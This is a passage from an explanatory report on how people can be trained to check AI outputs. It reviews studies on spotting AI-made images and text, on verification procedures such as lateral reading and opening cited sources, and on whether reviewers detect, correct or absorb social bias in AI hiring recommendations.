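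Feedback also helped people know when they were guessing. Without it, people who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time, whereas with it, the most confident answers were among the most accurate. This could be useful even if accuracy hardly improved, because reviewers who know which of their judgements are likely to be wrong can ask for help with them.

Each pair contained exactly one human text, which avoids the common problem of people raising their score by becoming more suspicious of everything. But reviewers at work usually see one text at a time and have to decide how suspicious to be. Milička and colleagues also gave feedback until the end, so their figures don't show how people perform after it stops.

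### Telling AI-made images from photographs

Feedback had no measurable effect in a larger experiment with images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no training and analysed the results of 1,112 Americans. One group read tips about common faults, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows. A second read the same tips beside example images, and a third had to find the faults in those images in a timed game. A fourth judged ten images and learned only whether each answer was right. A fifth read about how image generators work.

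Everyone then judged ten AI-made images and five real photographs. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages. The last column comes from a second test that 764 people took two weeks later.

| | AI-made images caught | Real photographs called fake | d′ | c | AI-made images caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 | 63.5% |
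| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 0.24 | 61.5% |
| Right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 0.38 | 63.6% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 | 64.0% |

Only the written tips, with or without examples, clearly raised the share of AI-made images that people caught. Tips with examples raised it by over five points more than tips alone, perhaps because "functional errors" are hard to picture without an example, such as a saucer floating under a cup.

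Practice alone was not enough. The people who received feedback had only ten images to learn from, and nobody told them which details showed that an image was fake. The Czech participants saw more examples and could compare two versions of the same passage, which may have made the differences easier to work out. The game's result is harder to explain, since the game used the same tips and examples as the most successful lesson. It may have taught people to find a fault in an image they already knew was fake, while the test required them to decide whether an image had a fault at all. The 30-second limit may also have left them less time to read.

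The tips with examples seem to have made people both better at telling the images apart and more suspicious. Geissler and colleagues predicted that their lessons would not increase suspicion of real photographs. They list this prediction as supported, but their tests of it were inconclusive. Allowing for chance, the lesson with examples could have lowered accuracy on real photographs by as much as 9 points or raised it by about 1.

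Even the average estimate matters when fakes are rare. Two thirds of the images in the test were AI-made. If only 5 in every 100 were, people with this lesson would catch 3.7 of the 5 fakes instead of 3.1, and would wrongly reject 19 of the 95 real photographs instead of about 15.

Two weeks later, none of the groups did significantly better than people with no training. The two groups that had read tips were still 4 to 5 points ahead. Some of the benefit may have lasted, but fewer people took the second test, so the gap could be due to chance.

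Kamali and colleagues trained intelligence analysts on many more examples. Their half-hour class used 50 AI-made images and seven real ones, and paused at intervals for the analysts to try the method on new images. Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) repeats the paper's headline gain of 9 points, but the fairer comparison gives a gain of 5 to 6.

That is still a better balance than in the study by Geissler and colleagues, because the analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. One possible reason is that the real images in the class had visible flaws, such as blurring from compression, and the instructor explained that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-made and warned against relying on any single clue. The study didn't test these parts of the class separately, so this is only a guess.

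After the class, analysts also gave more specific reasons. Before, they wrote comments like "hair" or "something looks off"; afterwards, one pointed out that doors don't open onto empty space. The share of comments that named a concrete clue rose from 33% to 42%, although only 11 analysts left comments both before and after, and an AI model classified the comments.

### From spotting AI to spotting errors

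None of these results shows that people can learn to find false statements in the same way. A reviewer of AI output already knows that an AI system wrote it and needs to judge whether it is true, which is a separate question because both people and AI systems can write accurate or inaccurate text.

An extra finger is visible in the image, so a trained reviewer can find it without checking another source. The false 70% in the library summary looks like a correct figure, and practice with the style of language models would not help a reviewer spot it. The reviewer has to check the survey table. Training in style could even do harm if reviewers came to assume that a natural-sounding paragraph was accurate.

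Visual clues also go out of date. Most of the fakes in these experiments came from image generators of 2024 or earlier, and a lesson about badly drawn hands becomes less useful as generators improve. A course on checking figures against their source doesn't have this problem, although the kinds of figures that models get wrong may change.

The image studies are more useful as a guide to giving feedback. Ten verdicts of "right" or "wrong" produced no measurable improvement, while five examples with an explanation raised the share of fakes people caught by 13 points. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, verdicts alone changed how much people trusted the assistant but didn't help them recognise a false claim. When a reviewer approves the false 70%, a trainer should therefore do more than mark the answer wrong, for example by opening the survey, pointing to the 240 people out of 400 who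 wanted longer hours, and asking the reviewer to find the next figure in the same way.

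## Teaching a procedure for checking claims

Looking up each percentage in its source is a procedure that works even when the reviewer suspects nothing. A reviewer who does this for the library summary will find the false 70%, which someone who checks only what seems odd will probably miss.

### Doubting an answer without checking it

Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, which studies of AI advice often mix up. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with at least one other source. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

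An employee may doubt a figure but leave it in because a meeting is about to start. A colleague may look the figure up, read the wrong row of the table and approve it. This is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at one. Someone else may reject a correct figure out of general distrust, without checking it.

Reviewers may doubt an output because something in it looks odd, such as a contradiction, or because they know that kind of content is often wrong. A reviewer who knows that models invent citations can check every citation, even those that look ordinary. Software can also highlight doubtful passages, but somebody still has to check them. Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content, so the idea that people look harder at the riskier kinds remains an assumption.

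Nearly all of those studies measured reliance, and few measured whether people doubted or checked anything. Trainers who record which sources people opened, as well as what they decided, have a better chance of telling whether a course made people better at checking or only more suspicious.

### What people say they check

In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13% of those who answered the question about checking said they always check what generative AI produces, and 18% said they don't check. Many check because they have seen AI make mistakes. Others check when the subject is important, the result is for work, or an error would embarrass them in front of other people.

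Among those who don't check, some use AI only for unimportant things, and some thought it must be right because it draws on the whole internet. A few checked at first but stopped as they came to trust it. That is reasonable if the answers they checked were correct, but it means the most experienced users may check least. One person whose employer requires staff to check every response described using a second tool on those "that seem suspect", so even people required to check everything may check only the answers they doubt.

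Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. The ratio of helpful to unhelpful marks was 4 to 1 for "Verify the results" and 1.5 to 1 for a reminder that AI can make mistakes. Several respondents wanted to know how to verify the results.

People's accounts of how they check claims are a poor guide to what they do. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) asked 230 first-year students how often they did things like comparing information with another source. The average answer fell between "sometimes" and "often". But when the same students judged four pieces of online content, only 7% looked elsewhere and reached the right conclusion for at least one.

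In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tracked clicks on source links instead of asking people whether they checked. They gave 308 American adults eight AI answers, four of which had links to sources. Participants opened a source about 26% of the time when links were available, and 189 people never opened one. In a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud as they worked, the rate was 64%. The tasks differed, but people may well check more when they know someone is observing them.

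### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can work out an answer first and then compare it with the AI's. This makes disagreements visible and gives the reviewer a chance to write "I don't know". In film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people almost stopped saying that once they could consult an AI.

Blanchard and colleagues list a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues on an experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. According to its title, such steps can reduce overreliance. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is one such step.

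But answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always stop people from adopting its errors. People answered first in both the EduPanel study and the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The video reviewers seldom moved towards a planted error, while many of the students gave up a correct answer. This may be because the reviewers had just watched the evidence, while the students were relying on what they knew. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. A trainer can still ask reviewers to write down their answer and the evidence for it, so that they can weigh that evidence against a persuasive AI answer.

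Nobody can check every sentence of a long text this way, so the procedure makes most sense for the one or two results that a decision depends on.

### Splitting the text into single claims

A sentence can contain a true statement and a false one, and a reviewer who confirms the true one may approve both. A library guide from Kalamazoo College therefore advises readers to break AI output into small pieces and evaluate each separately. The guide doesn't test this advice, but the other checks are hard to do on a whole paragraph.

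When splitting a text into claims, a reviewer has to include what the text takes for granted. The guide's example shows why. In it, ChatGPT is asked for an essay on the undergraduate studies of Jim Henson, the creator of the Muppets, at Ohio State University. The response says Henson joined the university's puppetry club and practised storytelling there, but he actually studied at the University of Maryland. A reviewer who lists only what each sentence adds would look for the puppetry club and might never check whether Henson attended Ohio State.

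### Opening the cited source

Kim and colleagues tested links with difficult yes-or-no questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. An invented AI called Theta got half the questions wrong. When its answers came without explanations, adding three links raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 22% to 32%. The share of correct answers they rejected fell from 33% to 27%. That fall could be due to chance, but the two changes together show that links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

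The next table covers answers with and without explanations, and separates the occasions when people opened a link from those when they didn't.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 19.5% | 27.3% |
| Links, but the person opened none | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Links, and the person opened at least one | 37.0% | 18.3% |

When people opened a source, they caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. They also spent longer on each question, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't open one. But people chose whether to open a source, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with or may already have doubted the answer.

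Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so they must have overlooked the evidence, misread it, or opened a page that didn't settle the question. Telling reviewers to "check the sources" is therefore too vague. They could instead copy out the sentence that supports each claim. If a source is real but doesn't support the claim, as with some of the cases cited in the Delaware court filing, they will find no sentence to copy.

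### Searching for the answer elsewhere

When the AI gives no source, or a poor one, a reviewer can search for the claim. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 American adults. Each person rated nine AI answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were genuine, three had minor hallucinations and three had major ones. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search, using a prefilled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives the average ratings.

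| | Genuine answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches lowered ratings of hallucinations by about the same amount, but only people who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher. Searching didn't just make people harsher, because the gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor hallucinations was 0.32 points without a search, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

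Even after searching, people rated the accuracy of minor hallucinations at about 3.4 out of 5, closer to accurate than inaccurate. About 91% of the results pages included a correct answer, so the search engine wasn't the main cause. Doing their own searches also made people more confident overall, so a reviewer who has searched and missed the error may defend the output more firmly than one who never searched.

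The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show what share of errors people caught. It also required one group to search, so it doesn't show that people would search unprompted. The usefulness of searching also depends on what information is available. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online can make people more likely to believe misinformation.

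### Lateral reading in schools

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar website rather than study it closely, and open new tabs to find out what others say about the site and its claims. Researchers call this lateral reading. Schools have taught it for several years, so it has been field-tested more than any other procedure in this section.

In spring 2019, researchers tested lessons in lateral reading in a required government course at all six high schools in one American district. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education, half of the students took the new lessons and half followed the usual curriculum. The researchers assigned classes at random, and Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports that the trained classes improved significantly at judging credibility. In Education Week (2023), one of the researchers wrote that trained students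 in Lincoln, Nebraska, "nearly doubled" their ability to make wise choices compared with their peers, though their scores may still have been low.

In the college study by Brodsky and colleagues, four instructors each taught some sections with lateral reading and some without. The 136 students taught lateral reading spent six class sessions on it and had three homework assignments, while the other 94 had ordinary civics lessons. On each of the four final problems, between 14% and 44% of the trained students searched elsewhere and judged the content correctly, compared with 0% to 1% of the others. On average, trained students did both on about one problem in four.

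Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. Students who judged the content correctly without searching didn't get full marks, so the untrained students' near-zero scores don't mean they were always fooled. The study is good evidence that teaching changes what students do, but weaker evidence of how much it improves their judgement. Self-reports alone would have missed even the change in behaviour, because the trained group's estimates of how often they checked rose only slightly more than the untrained group's, a difference that could easily be chance.

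CTRL-F, a Canadian school programme, takes about seven hours. CTRL-F's *The Evidence* reports that students read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% afterwards, with no decline six weeks later. These are the programme's own figures, and most of the students had no comparison group. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 students, of whom 316 were in classes with a matched group taught by the same teacher.

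*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. The 14 studies of lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for all the lessons. An effect of 0.55 would put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people. Lateral reading looks like the best approach, but its lead over the others is statistically uncertain. Results also varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a very large benefit.

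Across all the approaches, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). Similarly, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, many people opened a good source and still gave the wrong answer. Teaching people to look things up seems easier than teaching them to draw the right conclusion from what they find.

Short lessons for adults have had weaker results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned to investigate the news outlet, and others learned to search for the claim itself. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though not all of the gains were statistically clear. Two weeks later, the untrained group had also improved, and the researchers could no longer find a difference between the groups. AlphaGalileo's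 *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of three kinds of teaching with 459 students in Sweden.

### Lateral reading and chatbot answers

Teachers can already get lessons that apply lateral reading to AI. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate a chatbot's statements, and Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on AI search. Neither comes with a test of whether it works, and no trial of lateral reading lessons on chatbot answers seems to have been published. The search experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were told to search and had no lesson.

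The school results may not fully apply to checking chatbot outputs. Much of lateral reading is finding out who is behind a website, because a lobby group's page deserves less trust than a public health agency's. A chatbot's output always has the same source, so identifying it doesn't help a reviewer judge whether a particular sentence is true. A reviewer can still investigate the websites that the chatbot cites and search for each claim, as one of the German groups learned to do. The German trial is therefore a better guide than the school studies to what a short course for reviewers might achieve, and its effects were small.

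### Recomputing numbers and asking what is missing

People can catch some errors without an outside source. One question Kim and colleagues used was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives just under 50%, which contradicts the answer.

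Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People rejected the wrong answer 30% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 17% when it was consistent, though the questions with inconsistent explanations may have been easier for other reasons. People still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted about 70% of the time. A reviewer who routinely redoes every percentage, total and comparison doesn't have to notice a problem before checking.

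Omissions need a different approach, because there is no claim to look up. The wrong answers in both experiments were false statements, so the results can't show whether opening sources or searching helps people find what a text leaves out. A reviewer can ask a fixed set of questions about any summary of findings: who or what was counted, when, compared with what, and what else changed at the time. In the library summary, the first question would lead the reviewer to the page about who received the form. Before reading the AI's version, it helps to write down what a reader would need to know, since afterwards it is easy to think only about what the AI included.

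### Checking a briefing with eight claims

Suppose a council officer has to check this short briefing, which an AI system wrote from the council's evaluation of a bus scheme. The town and figures are invented.

> (1) Halden made its Saturday buses free for 26 weeks in 2025. (2) The average number of passengers rose from 2,000 to 2,600 a Saturday, (3) an increase of 60%. (4) The scheme cost £52,000, or £2,000 a week. (5) In a survey of local shopkeepers, 64% reported higher sales. (6) The neighbouring town of Marbeck has had free Saturday buses since 2023. (7) Most passengers in Halden said they would travel less if fares returned. (8) The council will decide in November whether to keep the scheme.

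The briefing cites the evaluation for everything except the sentence about Marbeck. Two of the claims are false. Adding 600 passengers to 2,000 is a 30% increase, not 60%. And 64% is the share of shopkeepers who wanted the scheme to continue, while only 31% reported higher sales.

The briefing also leaves out that engineering work closed the railway through Halden on the same 26 Saturdays. Some of the extra passengers were probably people who would otherwise have taken the train, so the rise may be weak evidence of the effect of free fares. The council's evaluation doesn't mention the closure either.

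The table shows what the officer would find by carrying out each step well. The times are rough estimates. The seven minutes for opening the evaluation allow one minute for each claim that cites it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a source took people about an extra minute.

| Step | Minutes | 60% increase | 64% with higher sales | Railway closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the rise in passengers before reading the briefing | 4 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
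| Split the briefing into claims | 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Open the evaluation and compare | 7 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Search for other sources | 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Recompute the numbers | 1 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Ask what is missing | 5 | Missed | Missed | Raises the question but doesn't answer it |

The evaluation gives the two passenger averages but no percentage, so opening it doesn't reveal that the 60% is wrong. An officer who found both averages there might mark the whole sentence as checked. Splitting up the text doesn't catch the error by itself, but it makes the percentage a separate claim to check.

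The search confirmed the claim about Marbeck. It also found two local news stories with the same passenger figures. The stories aren't independent support, although they look like it, because both reporters took the figures from the council's evaluation and would have repeated any errors in them.

The six steps don't reveal the railway closure. It is right to ask what else changed at the time, but the answer isn't in the evaluation, and only someone already thinking about trains would search for it. A colleague who commutes by rail might spot the problem at once. The officer can still send the briefing to someone who knows local transport, or add a line saying that nobody has checked for other causes of the rise.

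The full procedure takes 23 minutes for one paragraph, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the council will decide based on the paragraph. If the officer has only a minute, recomputing the numbers is the best use of it here, but that check would find nothing in a briefing without figures.

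## Recognising social bias in AI outputs

A council officer can check the Halden briefing one claim at a time, because each false claim contradicts a figure in the evaluation. A socially biased output may not contradict anything in its source. It can look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares many outputs.

### A shortlist with no wrong decisions

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company, and the two groups are equally qualified. An AI system shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A reviewer who opens any rejected woman's application will find nothing odd, because the system also rejected 70 men, many of them just as good.

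Even the totals don't settle the matter, since chance alone would produce some difference. A standard test compares the difference with the size that chance would normally produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of male and female applicants who were shortlisted (0.30 and 0.20), p is the share of all applicants who were shortlisted (0.25), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women who applied. This gives a z of about 1.63, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If the system shortlists 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the shares stay the same but z rises to about 2.31. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

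One reviewer usually sees far fewer cases than this. In a batch of ten men and ten women, the system would shortlist three men and two women on average, and in about 40% of such batches it would shortlist at least as many women as men. Training can't help a reviewer find a pattern that isn't in the batch, so someone has to add up the decisions from all the batches to find it.

The example also depends on the men and women being equally qualified, which a real employer can't assume. If they aren't, the difference in qualifications could explain a significant gap without any bias.

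### Changing only the group

Another test avoids that problem by submitting the same case twice and changing only the group, usually through the name, so qualifications can't explain a different result. Researchers used this method on employers long before they used it on AI. *FAIRE* (2025) cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 finding that résumés with names suggesting certain racial backgrounds brought fewer callbacks than identical résumés with other names. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* describes a University of Washington study that ran a name-based test on three language models. Across more than 3 million combinations of job, race and gender, the models preferred résumés with white-sounding names in 85% of cases, but those with women's names in only 11%.

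Paired cases can also reveal a bias with fewer applications. Suppose the company submits 100 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the system again shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. Perhaps 18 applications succeed under both names, 12 only under the man's and 2 only under the woman's. If the name made no difference, the 14 results that changed should split about evenly, so the test uses only those:

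z = (12 − 2) ÷ √(12 + 2) = 2.67

The same gap that was inconclusive with 200 separate applicants is now fairly strong evidence of bias. But language models can give different answers to identical requests, so one changed result proves little. The company should also submit some applications twice, unchanged, to see how often the result changes anyway.

Changing the name won't reveal every bias. If the system marks down career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, a man and a woman with the same break will get the same low score. The shortlist totals could still show the gap, so it makes sense to use both tests.

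A reviewer can run a similar test on text. In the library summary, where retired residents "asked" and immigrant residents "complained", the reviewer could swap the two groups in the survey data and request several new summaries. If the new summaries still say that immigrants "complained" and retired residents "asked", the wording depends on the group. Asking the model whether it is biased is a poor substitute for this test. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes research by Bai and colleagues in which most current models passed explicit tests of bias but still made biased associations when asked to pair words.

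### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Detecting a bias means seeing that the system treats groups differently. Reviewers who don't see this pattern can still sometimes resist the bias by keeping it out of their final decisions case by case. Reviewers can also add a bias of their own, even when the AI's output is fair.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) tested whether people detected and corrected bias in an algorithm's scores. The 260 participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources, reviewed the scores of eight applicants for each of two jobs. They could see each applicant's photo, name and qualifications, and could change the scores. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored the Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection.

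Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the decisions had favoured German applicants. Among those who had seen biased scores, 54 of 130 (42%) said yes, compared with 15 of 130 (12%) among those who had seen fair scores. Treating these as a catch rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1. Reviewers at work would probably notice bias less often, because these participants saw equally qualified applicants side by side and answered a question that named the bias.

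Participants also corrected some of the bias. According to the published averages, those who saw biased scores raised Turkish applicants' scores by about 6 points relative to German applicants' scores. Those who saw fair scores raised them by about 2 points, so only about 4 points were a response to the bias, at most about half of what the algorithm had deducted.

People who changed the scores more were no more likely to say they had noticed a bias. Some may have corrected scores that looked too low without realising that these belonged to Turkish applicants. This helps those applicants, but the employer won't learn that the system needs fixing.

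### Following biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people resist biased recommendations when they have little else to help them choose between candidates. They asked 528 Americans to pick three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

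Each person did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias came from tests of real language models, with the direction reversed for some participants. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people picked both White candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
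|---|---|---|
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. The candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable to use the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and no single choice was a mistake. People might follow a biased system less often when it recommends a clearly worse candidate.

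University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) concludes from the 90% figure that recognising AI bias isn't enough to negate it. But the paper reports only what participants thought of the recommendations' quality and importance, not whether they noticed any bias. They had little chance to notice it, since each person saw only one severely biased set, in which the AI recommended two candidates from the same group. A system choosing two of the four candidates at random would do that a third of the time. The experiment shows how easily reviewers who see a few cases each let bias through, but not what they do once they have recognised it.

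### Warnings about a biased AI

General warnings about errors have had weak and mixed effects on how people use AI advice, but people might find a systematic error easier to resist because it recurs. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with a non-social bias. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI was always wrong about one type of sample.

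The AI gave advice on 60 samples, ten of which were the misleading type. The researchers then switched it off, and participants judged 25 more samples alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning. It said AI systems can help reduce human error but "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The comparison groups read only the part about reducing human error. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but received no AI advice. The table shows how often each group misjudged the misleading type of sample.

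| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

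In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" did clearly better than those who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third while the AI was on. The paper concludes that the warning still protected people once it was off, because warned people then did about as well as people who never had AI advice, while unwarned people did significantly worse. This evidence is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant.

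In the first experiment, the warning doesn't seem to have made people reject good advice, since the groups made similar numbers of errors on the samples where the AI was right. But the task was unusually easy, because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common.

Even after a warning, people with AI advice made eight times as many errors as people without the advice (32% against 4%). About 85% of the warned people said they had detected errors in the advice, and this group estimated the AI's error rate at 20% on average, close to the true 17%. But the warning didn't identify which samples the AI got wrong, and people who noticed some errors still accepted others.

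People without advice also had to examine each sample to answer, while those with advice could just read the label above it. In an earlier paper, the same researchers suggest that the coloured labels drew attention away from the samples, and that people settled on a general rule for following the AI instead of judging each recommendation. Errors in the third experiment increased as the assisted phase went on, which fits that explanation.

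### Keeping the bias after the AI has gone

That earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), showed that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In an experiment with 199 people, the group with AI advice misjudged 35% of the misleading samples, while the group without it misjudged 6%. After the AI was turned off, the first group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the second. The first group also extended the error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They put an average of 2.9 out of five in the category that the AI's mistakes had favoured, compared with 2.2 for the second group.

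In another experiment, with 197 people, half of the participants started with AI advice and then worked without it. Their error rate barely fell when the advice stopped, from 37% to 33%. The other half judged 40 samples alone before they received any advice. They misjudged only 7% of the difficult type at first, but 37% once the AI began giving wrong advice. An employer therefore can't assume that people who have learned to do a job well without AI will resist its errors later.

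The 2026 warnings may have reduced this carry-over, but they made no clear difference to how people classified the evenly mixed samples. None of these experiments shows how long an inherited bias lasts, because they tested people without the AI only immediately after they had used it. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but showing that would require testing people days or weeks later.

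*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems, including a widely used image generator, became more biased. A reviewer who has absorbed a system's bias is less likely to notice it, and replacing the system won't immediately remove the reviewer's bias.

### Overseers who knew that the AI could discriminate

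Lawmakers included human oversight in the EU's AI Act partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment to test whether oversight does this (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The researchers told them about the AI's bias, so they didn't have to detect it themselves.

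The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or repaid more. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

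The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a reviewer might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI still changed whom they favoured. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no gender preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

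EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim, but the professionals had a reason to follow a biased system even if they saw the bias, because most would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did by their own choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Training people to detect bias wouldn't resolve that conflict. The employer has to tell reviewers what to do when a discriminatory recommendation looks profitable.

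The experiment can't show whether disclosing the bias helped, because everyone who used the generic AI received the same disclosure. They might have followed the AI more without it.

Before choosing, the German professionals said they preferred German applicants, and the Italians said they preferred Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI.

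*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, another hiring study, conducted in Germany, found that reviewers were less likely to select candidates of a foreign race when the AI recommended them. The paper suggests that a general aversion to algorithms may be the cause. An employer who counts every override as a sign of careful review would miss this pattern. Comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI for each group would better indicate whether they are removing bias or adding it.

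### Whether knowing one's own prejudice helps

Courses on unconscious bias often use an implicit association test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when White faces and high-status words share a key is said to associate the two. It seems plausible that people who have thought about their own prejudices will be quicker to notice bias in a model's output. Wilson and colleagues came closest to testing this, by giving some participants the association test before the hiring task and others after it.

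People who took the test first chose less stereotypically. They were about 13% more likely to prefer Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13% less likely to prefer Asian candidates for low-status ones. The University of Washington reports this as a 13% drop in bias. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between particular groups was.

The result also doesn't show that people resisted the AI, because it combines all the scenarios, including those with no AI and those where the AI's bias ran against the usual stereotype. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for a high-status job, people made a less stereotypical choice by following it. The test may have made people think about race and status, which could change their choices without helping them notice anything about the recommendations. Neither people's test scores nor their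 stated beliefs about the groups predicted their decisions.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach directly examined whether people's attitudes were related to their detection of bias. People who agreed more with prejudiced statements, such as that Turkish people should not push themselves where they are not wanted, were somewhat less likely to report a bias towards Germans (r = 0.18). But this calculation included the 130 people whose algorithm was fair, so the less prejudiced participants may have been more willing to say that Germans had an advantage, whether or not this was true. The resulting statistical model classified 73.5% of people correctly, the same percentage as assuming that nobody noticed a bias.

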